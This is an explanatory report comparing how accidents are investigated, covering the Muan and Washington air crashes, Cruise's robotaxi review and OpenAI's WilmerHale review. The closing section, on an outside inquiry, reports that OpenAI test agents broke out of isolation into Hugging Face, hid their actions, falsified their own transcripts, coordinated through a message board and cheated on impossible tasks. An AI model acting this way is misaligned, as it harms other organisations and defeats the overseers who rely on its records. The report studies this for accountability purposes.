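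A separate government inspection began after searchers found what appeared to be human bone among the stored wreckage in February 2026. The inspectors reported in April that emergency services had ended the original search too early, and that the board had broken its own rules by leaving wreckage outdoors for a long time. They asked for action against 12 officials. 경향신문's *제주항공 참사 유해, 졸속 수색 종료에 방치* reported that these included four ministry officials, who were to answer for damaging the independence of the board's investigation. This is the best evidence of interference in the case, because it comes from the government. It is still unclear what the four did or whether their actions changed any finding.

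Within days of the crash, police had begun their own investigation and raided Jeju Air and the airport's operator, according to Fortune's *South Korea police raid Jeju Air Muan airport after deadly crash* (2025). On 11 August 2026 they also searched the ministry, according to 이's *경찰 여객기참사 특별수사단, 한국공항공사·국토부 등 압수수색* (2026). Two weeks later they referred seven ministry officials to prosecutors. 김's *경찰, '무안공항 여객기 참사' 국토부 공무원 7명 송치…허위자료 작성 혐의* (2026) reports that police accuse the officials of writing and distributing false documents just after the crash, which said that the localizer met the rules. The accusation is unproven, but it concerns the ministry's first public account of the mound.

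### The board's new position

In January 2026, Parliament passed the law that moved the board under the Prime Minister, and it took effect on 28 February. The board has up to 11 members, only two of them full-time. Choi Ki-young, an aerospace professor, has been its part-time chairman since 17 July. 정 (2026), in *항공·철도사고조사위원회 위원장에 최기영 인하대 교수*, quotes him promising to speed up the Muan investigation and make the board more independent.

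The move ends the ministry's authority over the people who investigate it. But the Prime Minister belongs to the same government as the transport minister, so the board is still closer to the executive than its American counterpart. The families wanted a more thorough break, and asked the new board to discard the existing findings, replace its members, restart the investigation and give relatives a formal role. Starting again would delay the investigation and discard some findings that support the families' case against the ministry.

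In October 2026, searchers finished searching the mound a second time and recovered 62.1 kilograms of aircraft wreckage (이, 2026, *제주항공 참사 로컬라이저 둔덕 재수색 완료...기체 잔해 62.1㎏ 수습*). In November, the cabinet approved a dedicated airport safety unit in the ministry and matching regional offices, with 27 extra staff in total, according to SBS's *공항 안전 전담부서 신설…호남항공청 내년 상반기 출범 추진*. By December 2026, two years after the crash, there was no sign that the board had published a final report.

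China's Civil Aviation Administration has published no final report on China Eastern Flight 5735, a Boeing 737-800 that dived into a hillside in March 2022, killing all 132 people aboard. Most of what the public knows comes from the NTSB, the American accident board, which read the flight recorders in its Washington laboratory and released data in spring 2026 in reply to a freedom of information request. The fuel switches of both engines had moved from "run" to "cutoff" together at 29,000 feet, according to AsiaOne's *US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off*. A pilot has to pull each switch up before moving it, so an accidental movement is unlikely, but the data do not show who moved them. Hindustan Times' *China's 2022 plane crash detail brings lens back on fuel switch* explains that the voice recorder had its own battery and probably captured much of the descent. China has not released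 the recording. View from the Wing's *Pilots Shut Off Both Engines Before China Eastern 737 Crash*, a travel blog post, says that the NTSB kept no copy, and that Chinese authorities refused requests for information because disclosure could endanger national security or social stability. This reason is less certain than the data, because the post does not identify the document it comes from and the Chinese regulator did not answer Reuters' questions.

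### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, American Airlines Flight 5342 was approaching Reagan airport from the south. A controller asked the pilots to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, and they agreed. An Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying down the Potomac on Route 4, a charted helicopter route that crossed the approach to runway 33. Its instructor pilot twice told the controller that he could see the jet and asked for "visual separation", which meant the helicopter's crew would keep clear of the jet by watching it. The crew were probably looking at another aircraft. The helicopter and the jet collided at about 278 feet, killing everyone on board both.

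The route allowed very little room for error. A helicopter flying along the river's eastern bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to runway 33. The gap was smaller further from the bank, and the chart set no limit on how far out a pilot could fly. The Black Hawk was also above the 200-foot limit, and the Army had not made its pilots aware of how far off a working altimeter could be.

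The Trump administration focused on the helicopter crew's mistakes and, responding to a lawsuit by victims' relatives, said that the crew and the controllers had both contributed to the crash, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say*. Those mistakes were real, but an investigation limited to them would not have examined why the government had put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach.

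The NTSB was free to ask whether government faults contributed to the Washington accident. Congress requires the agency to establish the facts and probable cause of every civil aviation accident in the country. The NTSB is not part of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, the agency that regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. Because an airliner was involved, the investigation could also cover the Army.

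### What the NTSB found

Between 50 and 60 NTSB staff worked on the case and gathered 19,000 pages of evidence. The agency held a three-day hearing in the summer of 2025 and adopted its conclusions on 27 January 2026. Its chairwoman sent Congress the analysis from the final report with her testimony, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

At the FAA, the investigators found that the danger had been visible for years:

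- Between January 2018 and February 2025, radar data recorded 4,067 occasions when an aeroplane and a helicopter on Route 1 or Route 4 came within 1,000 feet of each other. In 348 of them the distance was 500 feet or less.
- After a near miss in 2013, a group of the airport's own controllers proposed moving or abolishing the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members of the group recalled no explanation of why nobody adopted it.
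- The same group asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that term for dangers on the ground.
- FAA rules required a review of helicopter charts every year, but the agency could not document any for the Washington chart.

Homendy put the last point more strongly in public. Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters that she said Route 4 had existed since 1986 and "not a single annual review was done". The report says only that there is no evidence of such reviews, and missing records alone can't prove that none took place.

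The Army had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, so it didn't know how often they flew above the permitted height. Pilots in the brigade filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. Until shortly before the collision, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flying.

NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* puts the FAA first in its statement of probable cause, citing the position of the helicopter route, the missing reviews, the failure to act on warnings and the system's heavy reliance on visual separation. It also lists the helicopter crew, the overloaded tower team and the Army's failure over altimeters as causes. The investigators rejected the convenient explanation of a controller shortage. One controller was handling both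 helicopters and aeroplanes that night, but enough staff were present to divide the work.

The investigation came closest to examining Congress's role when it looked at traffic. Controllers had tried to reduce arrivals at Reagan airport, which members of Congress use to travel to and from their districts. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an official would not pass a request up the FAA's management chain, and that an internal memo in the NTSB's evidence records the explanation that "it's too political". The NTSB named the unsustainable arrival rate as a contributing factor and asked the FAA to reassess the rate and limit airline schedules. It addressed none of its 50 recommendations to Congress, and its statement of cause does not mention lawmakers. The Columbia board had gone further by naming Congress and the White House.

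### Independence without full access

The NTSB's independence did not guarantee the FAA's cooperation. The NTSB reported that the FAA had many times failed to supply information it had agreed to provide, or had given incomplete answers. In January 2026 the FAA told the investigators that it had analysed helicopter traffic around the airport in depth, but it had not given them the analysis by the time they finished the report. One safety specialist would not speak to them until her retirement was final. At the hearing, staff had to separate FAA managers from their subordinates because of concern that the managers were influencing the answers. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* reports that Homendy told a Senate committee she had made everyone promise not to retaliate against witnesses, and that retaliation had occurred anyway.

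Outsiders cannot tell what the missing material would have shown. But the investigators could publish their complaint and treat the FAA's conduct as evidence about its safety culture. Both would have been harder for an accident board inside the same department as the FAA.

| | Muan | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Accident board | Inside the responsible ministry until February 2026, then under the Prime Minister | Independent of the regulator, its department and the Army |
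| Government bodies at issue | The ministry and Korea Airports Corporation | The FAA and the Army |
| First public finding against them from the board's work | January 2026, released by members of parliament | March 2025, in an urgent report by the NTSB |
| Reported obstruction | Inspectors sought discipline for four ministry officials over the board's independence | The FAA left requests unanswered, and witnesses feared retaliation |
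| Final report | No sign of one by December 2026 | February 2026 |

Independence can't explain all of these differences, because the NTSB also has long experience and could assign a large staff to the case. The South Korean board covered the mound in its interim report. Its lack of independence mattered most for publication and for questions about the ministry's conduct, which parliament, auditors, inspectors and the police took up instead. The NTSB could ask the FAA similar questions in a single investigation, including why managers had ignored their own controllers.

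### The recommendations the FAA did not accept

The FAA acted quickly on the most obvious danger. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urged it to ban helicopters from the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport whenever aeroplanes were landing on runway 33. Three days later the FAA removed that stretch from its charts, which the NTSB recorded as exceeding its recommendation. FAA (2025) also lists an end to mixed helicopter and aeroplane traffic at the airport among its changes.

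The 50 recommendations of January 2026 asked for much more. The FAA received 33, the Army eight and a military aviation policy board five. The other four went to the Department of Transportation, its inspector general and a committee that sets technical standards. On 14 September 2026 the NTSB announced that the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 were "unacceptable". Shepardson (2026) explains in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that the NTSB uses this label when an agency disagrees, offers an alternative that would not solve the problem or takes too long. The 11 responses are therefore not necessarily outright refusals, and the FAA has not necessarily carried out the other 22 recommendations.

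The main dispute is over ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and can warn pilots about them. The NTSB wants it, with an audible alert, in every aircraft that flies where broadcasting is required. In a simulation of the accident, such a system warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and indicated where to look. The system they had on board warned them about 20 seconds before it, with only the words "Traffic, traffic".

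In the simulation, the helicopter received a warning 48 seconds before the collision. The Black Hawk's pilots already had tablets that could display such traffic, but they were probably too busy flying at low level to look at them, and could not have heard a tablet alert over the engine noise. The simulation therefore supports the NTSB's demand for an alert that pilots can hear, not just a screen in the cockpit.

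After a 2019 collision in Alaska, the NTSB recommended ADS-B In for some air tour operators. In November 2024, two months before the Washington accident, the FAA replied that the existing requirements were adequate. At the hearing the following summer, a senior FAA official said the agency supported a wider requirement. By September 2026, the FAA had still not told the NTSB whether it intended to write the rule. Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, said the agency could proceed without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers.

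The FAA told the NTSB that it had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities, was reviewing them in six more and had issued a directive to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart. A regulator must also consider the cost of new equipment and whether operators can install it in time, and the NTSB was judging the replies to its own proposals. These are reasons to read "unacceptable" as one side's view, but they don't explain why the FAA supported a requirement at a public hearing and then declined to say whether it would impose one.

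A National Academies committee that studied Reagan airport at Congress's request partly supported the NTSB late in 2026. It found that the FAA had not consistently used its safety data to identify new hazards or check whether its remedies worked, according to AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*. The committee prioritized existing warning technology for general aviation and developing better systems for helicopters and larger aircraft. It also recommended that Congress have the FAA publish a full assessment of safety and capacity before allowing more flights there.

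Congress could settle the argument over ADS-B In by requiring it by law. The Senate unanimously passed a safety bill in December 2025, but the bill fell one vote short in the House, where a fast-track procedure required a two-thirds majority. The House passed its own bill by 396 votes to 10 in April 2026, and lawmakers were still negotiating late that year.

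## Cruise's review of its own robotaxi accident, 2023 to 2024

Public bodies led the investigations of the air accidents, whatever their ties to government. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, and the fullest published account came from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired. The firm worked fast, read the staff's private messages and produced a report that humiliated Cruise's managers. It also concluded that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. About ten months after the report, Cruise accepted a criminal charge that included an intent to obstruct or influence a federal investigation.

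### Two collisions and a manoeuvre

Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, and General Motors (GM) owned most of the company. Cruise (2024) filed Quinn Emanuel's report with a California regulator and attached a redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had also hired.

According to Exponent's reconstruction, on the evening of 2 October a woman crossed a junction on Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal and paused in the lane next to the Cruise car's. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, where she landed 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The Cruise car began to brake about half a second after she landed and hit her at 18.6 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

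Exponent thought a human driver probably could not have avoided the woman either. To stop in time, the car would have had to start braking the moment she landed, and people usually need more than a second to react. Exponent did find one weakness in the software, which had tracked the woman and the Nissan accurately but had not allowed for a collision between them.

The car's next actions were harder to excuse:

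1. Just before the impact, the laser sensors had only the woman's raised leg in view. The software misjudged her position and classified the collision as a side impact, although she was in front of the car.
2. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. For this side impact, the software instead told the car to pull over in the outermost lane.
3. The car was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not accept the position as a stopping place.
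4. After a halt of less than a tenth of a second, the car drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped only when one rear wheel had turned so differently from the others that the software detected a fault.

A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without finding out what had happened.

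The police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault for the first collision, but Cruise's software caused the dragging. An account that ended when the robotaxi first stopped would therefore leave out the part for which Cruise was most clearly responsible.

### What Cruise told people

In the first few hours, Cruise's executives apparently did not know about the dragging. They concentrated on correcting news reports that blamed the robotaxi without mentioning the Nissan. Shortly before 1 a.m. Cruise published a statement about the hit-and-run driver. Its press staff also prepared a line for reporters saying that the car had stopped completely immediately after the impact. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood on the road, but nobody told the executives about it that night.

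At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues in a chat channel that the car seemed to have moved with the woman under it. Staff discussed this at a 6 a.m. meeting of more than 100 people. They received the full video, 45 seconds of footage from nine cameras, at 6:28.

That day Cruise briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator; the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued permits for driverless cars; and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulated paid passenger services.

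| Time on 3 October | Audience | What Cruise showed or said | Was the dragging discussed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning and afternoon | Journalists | A video ending at about the moment of impact, and the claim that the car had stopped at once | No |
| 9:05 or 10:05 a.m. (Quinn Emanuel gives both) | The mayor's office | The full video, over a poor connection | No |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | A video that kept cutting out | No |
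| 11:30 a.m. | DMV | Probably the full video, with interruptions | No |
| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC | A summary by telephone | No |
| 3:30 p.m. | The city's transport, police and fire departments | The full video, without interruptions | Yes, after officials asked |

Cruise's staff planned to play the video and wait for questions. Some of them learned of the dragging only while watching the video with officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). But before the NHTSA meeting, deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes. After the meeting, another company lawyer, Andrew Rubenstein, told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. Neither lawyer made sure that NHTSA heard about the movement.

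Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. Less than an hour later it filed the written report that NHTSA requires within a day of such a crash. The form required a description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out that the car had dragged the woman forward. Cruise said in a second report, on 10 October, that it had nothing to update. It did not include the dragging until its third report, on 3 November, after GM had urged it to.

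The DMV waited longer for the full video. It requested the nine-camera footage on 10 October, but three days later Cruise showed officials a different compilation, which left out the best angles of the car moving again after its first stop. One official immediately objected that this was not the video they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. Cruise uploaded the full video that day. The objection supports Cruise's claim that it had played the nine-camera video on 3 October, but not that officials had seen all of it. The DMV maintained that the footage shown on 3 October had ended when the car first stopped, and said it had learned of the later movement from another agency.

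The CPUC also disputed Cruise's account. The employee who telephoned the CPUC said he had offered to show the video, but the CPUC's analyst swore that he had not. Cruise's written answers of 19 October described the manoeuvre without mentioning the person under the car, but Cruise enclosed the video with them.

Cruise gave journalists the most misleading account. At 6:45 a.m. on 3 October, its senior leaders discussed the dragging and decided not to change their public statement. An employee wrote that they were leaning towards sharing nothing more "unless we're backed into a corner". Press staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately, although senior members of the press team knew it had not. When *Forbes* asked about the dragging two days later, Cruise chose not to answer.

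### The questions and the evidence

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel started work the next day for three joint clients: Cruise, its holding company and GM's holding company. The clients asked the firm whether Cruise had failed to tell the DMV about the manoeuvre, whether it had played the full video to NHTSA, and how it had dealt with the CPUC and other officials. The clients chose these questions, but the questions closely followed the regulators' accusations, and one quoted the suspension order. The firm also examined what Cruise had told the press.

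Cruise gave the lawyers unlimited access to its staff and documents. They collected more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, and delivered a 105-page report in three months. An outside investigator with a subpoena might have needed three months just to obtain the chat messages, because many were to or from company lawyers and would normally be protected by legal privilege.

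The lawyers did not interview any regulators, so for the disputed meetings they relied mainly on the memories of Cruise's staff and on documents from the time. They also lost some witnesses when Cruise dismissed 24 per cent of its workforce in December, during the review. Two people who had monitored the car remotely were among those who then declined an interview or did not reply. According to notes from Cruise's own earlier inquiry, one had said you could "see and hear the bumps", and the other had seen the car pulling over.

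Quinn Emanuel did not consider the missing interviews essential. That judgement is reasonable for the meetings on 3 October, because the messages show what many participants already knew. It is less convincing for the night before, when the remote operators may have been among the first at Cruise to know that the car had moved.

### What neither firm assessed

The review's largest omission was the safety of Cruise's cars. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the cars' safety and the company's safety processes were outside its mandate and better left to people with engineering expertise. Exponent had that expertise, but it also put Cruise's overall safety systems, culture and technology outside its scope. Each firm had a fair reason for limiting its scope, but Cruise had commissioned two reports without asking either firm to assess whether its cars had been fit to operate without drivers.

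Exponent explained why the software chose the wrong manoeuvre in this accident. It relied on Cruise's data and said it had not had time to evaluate every relevant part of the software's design. Cruise redacted many pages as confidential business information, including much of the analysis of what the car did after the impact. The unredacted text does not explain how Cruise had tested the pull-over manoeuvre before using it on public roads, or whether anyone had considered that a person might be under the car.

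Quinn Emanuel did record one important safety decision. The day after the accident, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify it. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. The lawyers did not assess whether the decision was sound. About a month later, Cruise recalled 950 of its driving systems because a car could pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still. The recall is good evidence that the decision was worth assessing, though it does not prove that the decision was unreasonable given what the executives knew on 3 October.

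GM's role also received little scrutiny. Quinn Emanuel said that Cruise largely operated independently of GM, and mentioned GM mainly as favoring fuller disclosure. Both points may be accurate, but GM was one of the firm's clients for the review. When Cruise waived privilege over many of its own lawyers' messages, it excluded privileged communications with GM, so outsiders could not examine them.

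### Dishonesty or bad management

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. No one at Cruise had taken charge of ensuring that officials received a complete account, and a paralegal had been mainly responsible for the crash reports. The law firm called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". It concluded that the evidence reviewed so far "does not establish" that employees had intended to mislead regulators.

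Quinn Emanuel mainly argued that Cruise would hardly have sent the full video to one regulator and played it to city officials if it had meant to hide the dragging from another regulator on the same day. This is a strong argument against a company-wide plan, but a weaker one against the possibility that individuals kept quiet and hoped nobody would ask. Employees gave second-hand accounts of a colleague's relief that the DMV had not noticed the dragging, and one recalled words to the effect of "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel replied, correctly, that relief after a meeting does not prove an intention to deceive before it.

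The omission of the dragging from the written report of 3 October is harder to explain. The paralegal who drafted the report said he did not know about the dragging, but he sent the draft for approval to a group that included Fenrick and Rubenstein, who both knew. The final version replaced "launching" with "deflecting" in the description of the first collision but still did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel attributed the omission to weak supervision and a misreading of NHTSA's rules. Some staff said they had thought the form covered only the collision, although it asked for "post-crash details".

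Quinn Emanuel's conclusion about intent also covered only regulators. The firm criticised Cruise for letting journalists believe that only the Nissan's part mattered, but it did not say whether employees had meant to mislead the press and the public. Its evidence on that question was much less favourable to Cruise.

### The penalties

| Authority | Finding or accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Cruise had not disclosed the manoeuvre, and its cars might not respond safely to accidents involving pedestrians | Suspension of the driverless permits, October 2023 |
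| CPUC | Cruise had withheld information for 15 days and made misleading public comments | $112,500, June 2024 |
| NHTSA | Cruise had filed incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million, September 2024 |
| Justice Department | Cruise had given NHTSA a false record, intending to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, November 2024 |

The penalties came to about $2.1 million. The suspension probably did Cruise more damage, because it closed the company's driverless service in California. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had offered $75,000 to settle a case that could have led to a fine of $1.5 million, and the CPUC settled for a sum much closer to the offer. The source for NHTSA's fine is *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian* (2024), apparently a repost of a news article.

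The Justice Department's case concerned intent. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes an agreement in which Cruise admitted the charge and accepted responsibility. Prosecutors could revive the case if Cruise broke the agreement's terms. The charge centred on the written report of 3 October. Prosecutors accepted that technical difficulties had interrupted the video at the NHTSA meeting.

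Cruise announced in January that it accepted the conclusions of the law firm Quinn Emanuel, but in November it admitted, against its own interest, an offence that the firm's report gave readers little reason to expect. The admission does not flatly contradict the report, which said only that the evidence reviewed by January did not establish an intent to mislead. Prosecutors may have seen more evidence. No court tested the charge, and a company may admit an offence to avoid a trial. The admission also does not identify which employee had the intent.

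### What a company gains from a damaging report

Quinn Emanuel's report came out eight months before NHTSA imposed its fine and nearly ten months before the Justice Department announced its agreement. It made public the names of executives, their messages and a detailed account of who knew what. Eleven employees directly or indirectly involved in the briefings had left Cruise before the report came out. Readers could use the report's evidence to dispute its conclusions, but few may have done so. Luu, who published notes on the report, read five news stories about it and suspected that the writers of four had not read the report itself.

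Quinn Emanuel wrote its report as privileged advice to the boards, and a client can usually decide whether anyone else reads such advice. On 12 January a CPUC judge ordered Cruise to submit the report with its settlement motion by the end of the month. Cruise released it on 25 January and said that its board had chosen to publish "in full transparency". Publication was therefore only partly voluntary, although Cruise could have asked the judge to keep the report confidential and instead gave it to all its main regulators.

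Candour also helped Cruise legally. Prosecutors listed its thorough internal investigation, and its publication of the findings, among their reasons for offering the agreement. They also gave credit for the departure of the employees Cruise had identified as responsible. A report that blamed those managers helped the new leadership present itself as the remedy. A finding of deliberate deception would have been more dangerous because it could have supported criminal charges. Nothing in the published record shows that Quinn Emanuel softened its conclusion for this reason. However, its communications with Cruise remained privileged, so outsiders cannot check how they settled the scope or discussed drafts.

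### The WilmerHale review at OpenAI

OpenAI commissioned a similar review at about the same time and published far less of it. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and several of the directors who had dismissed him stepped down. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events that led to his dismissal.

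OpenAI announced the outcome in March 2024. According to its summary, WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The firm found that trust between Altman and the previous board had broken down, that the board had acted within its discretion, and that his conduct had not required his removal. Also according to the summary, the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Altman rejoined the board at the same time.

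The review's stated remit was Altman's dismissal, and did not include the safety of OpenAI's products or how the company handled risks. The review could therefore establish whether safety concerns had prompted the directors to act, but not whether any such concerns were justified. OpenAI's summary did not describe the conduct that had led the directors to lose trust in Altman. It gave only the conclusions, whereas the Cruise report let readers compare a disputed conclusion with the messages it was based on.

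Later press reports said that WilmerHale briefed directors orally and never produced a full written report. If so, OpenAI has no such report to release, and a regulator or court that wanted to check the findings would have to go back to the witnesses and original documents.

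## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions on computers over many steps. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, and some tried to hide what they had done.

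OpenAI let three outside researchers read the agents' records and publish their findings. But it chose the dates they could examine and could redact anything not already public. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. The researchers disclosed these limits, and admitted that worry about discouraging AI developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected how they wrote the report.

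### The agreement of 29 July

METR is a nonprofit organisation that tests whether advanced AI models could cause a catastrophe. Two of its researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced the work the same day. OpenAI said the researchers would publish the terms and scope of their work with the findings, so readers could at least learn what the investigation had not covered.

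Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions in the agreement:

1. Which models took part in the attack, and had OpenAI deployed them internally, only tested them or never meant to release them?
2. What prompts and instructions had the agents received?
3. What were the agents' main actions, and in what order?
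4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did different copies of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the behaviour?

METR had already suggested close equivalents of the first six. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because an agent first gained administrator access to one of its internal software services that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. The agents' records and Hugging Face's own account both supported the end date. The investigators had to rely on OpenAI's word for the start date because checking it was outside their scope.

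In practice the investigators examined a shorter period, about a week, because almost all their records dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's technical report covers the agents' behaviour from 8 May to 19 July, more than ten weeks. The week they examined included the whole attack on Hugging Face, so the investigators saw much more of the important activity than the number of days suggests. But they did not see the first signs of the behaviour in May, or most of what the agents later did to OpenAI's own systems.

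The other terms were as follows:

| | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Time at OpenAI | Two days planned, six in the end |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Main model | No access |
| Other data | Only what OpenAI supplied on request |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
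| Publication | A right to describe the broad scope and terms; OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |

METR does not take payment for such assessments but accepts free use of a developer's models. The investigators used OpenAI's models to analyse transcripts, many of which were too long for a person to read in the time available. Free use of models for the investigation itself is less of an inducement than a fee, but it still made the work depend on OpenAI, which also had to raise the limit on how fast the investigators could use its models.

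The lack of access to the main model restricted the investigators more. An internal research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, and the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5 per cent. OpenAI had deactivated the research model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Deactivating a model that had just broken into another company was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would behave the same way, or worse, in slightly different situations.

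### The questions METR had proposed

On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR published a proposal for investigating serious misbehaviour by AI agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them in depth. Investigators would establish what the agents had done and then look for the causes in the developer's training methods.

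| METR's proposal | The agreement with OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, how they reasoned, and whether they deceived people or colluded | In scope |
| Whether the incident was part of a broader pattern | Out of scope |
| Whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances | Out of scope |
| How the behaviour arose in training | Out of scope |
| Whether the developer's remedies would deal with the causes | Out of scope |
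| Access to all the models involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete for one week, after two extensions |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |

The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Wijk and colleagues mention several narrower exclusions. They were not to assess whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else, or whether the research model might affect OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by generating training data for them.

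The agreed questions mainly covered what the agents had done and how they had reasoned. Most of the omitted questions were about why OpenAI had produced agents that behaved this way and whether it could happen again. An air accident board with a similar scope could examine what the pilots had done and said, but not how the airline had trained them.

Agents that found the message board received requests and assignments from other agents, and many carried them out. A researcher at OpenAI told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain this behavior. The investigators reported the remark but could not look into it, because the effects of training were out of scope.

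METR had accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The agreement fits that description of a first stage, but the terms that Wijk and colleagues describe include no later stage to examine the causes.

The outside investigators give OpenAI's reasons for the dates in the scope, but they don't explain why the other questions were left out or say which side proposed each omission. OpenAI's ongoing investigation and the secrecy of its training methods are plausible reasons, but the two sides could still have agreed to return to the omitted questions later.

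The question OpenAI added was a good one. The creators of the ExploitGym test estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. The investigators found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. The 22 per cent figure is lower than the creators' estimate, perhaps because a model can sometimes reach an answer by an unintended route, but both support the explanation that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat.

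The addition made the scope less balanced. The investigators could consider whether a test designed by other people had encouraged the agents to misbehave, but not whether OpenAI's training had, so readers have an outside opinion only on the test. There is no sign that OpenAI wanted to shift the blame, since its own report says that training contributed.

### From two days to six

The investigators first worked at OpenAI from the evening of 29 July to the night of 31 July. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and received about 200 more after asking for broader data. The full copy of the agents' messages arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the records were.

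On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for a fuller set of records. They offered to publish without it as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble the records, but invited them back for 5 and 6 August.

By then the investigators could test how much their transcripts were missing. They chose 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the agents behind only three of those 15. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. This was a reasonable method, but it missed most of the agents' work.

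OpenAI told the investigators about this result, though it could have kept it to itself and published, and invited them back for 15 and 16 August. This time it supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple search they could understand and check. The investigators repeated their test and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages. They concluded that their records now covered just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July.

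The third visit added evidence and changed the findings. Wijk and colleagues learned only then that some agents had succeeded in falsifying entries in their own transcripts. They also discovered that a term they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had coordinated much of the others' work.

Concealment was one of the seven agreed questions, and a report published after the second visit would have answered it incompletely. This is the clearest evidence that the limits on access mattered. The extra records probably don't fully explain the discovery, because the investigators also used the visit to design a new search for tampering.

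Six days did not give the investigators enough time to use everything they collected. They had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, but they did not have time to read and include much of the resulting analysis from three of the searches, which covered large joint projects, the agents' team structures and attempts to evade automated security checks.

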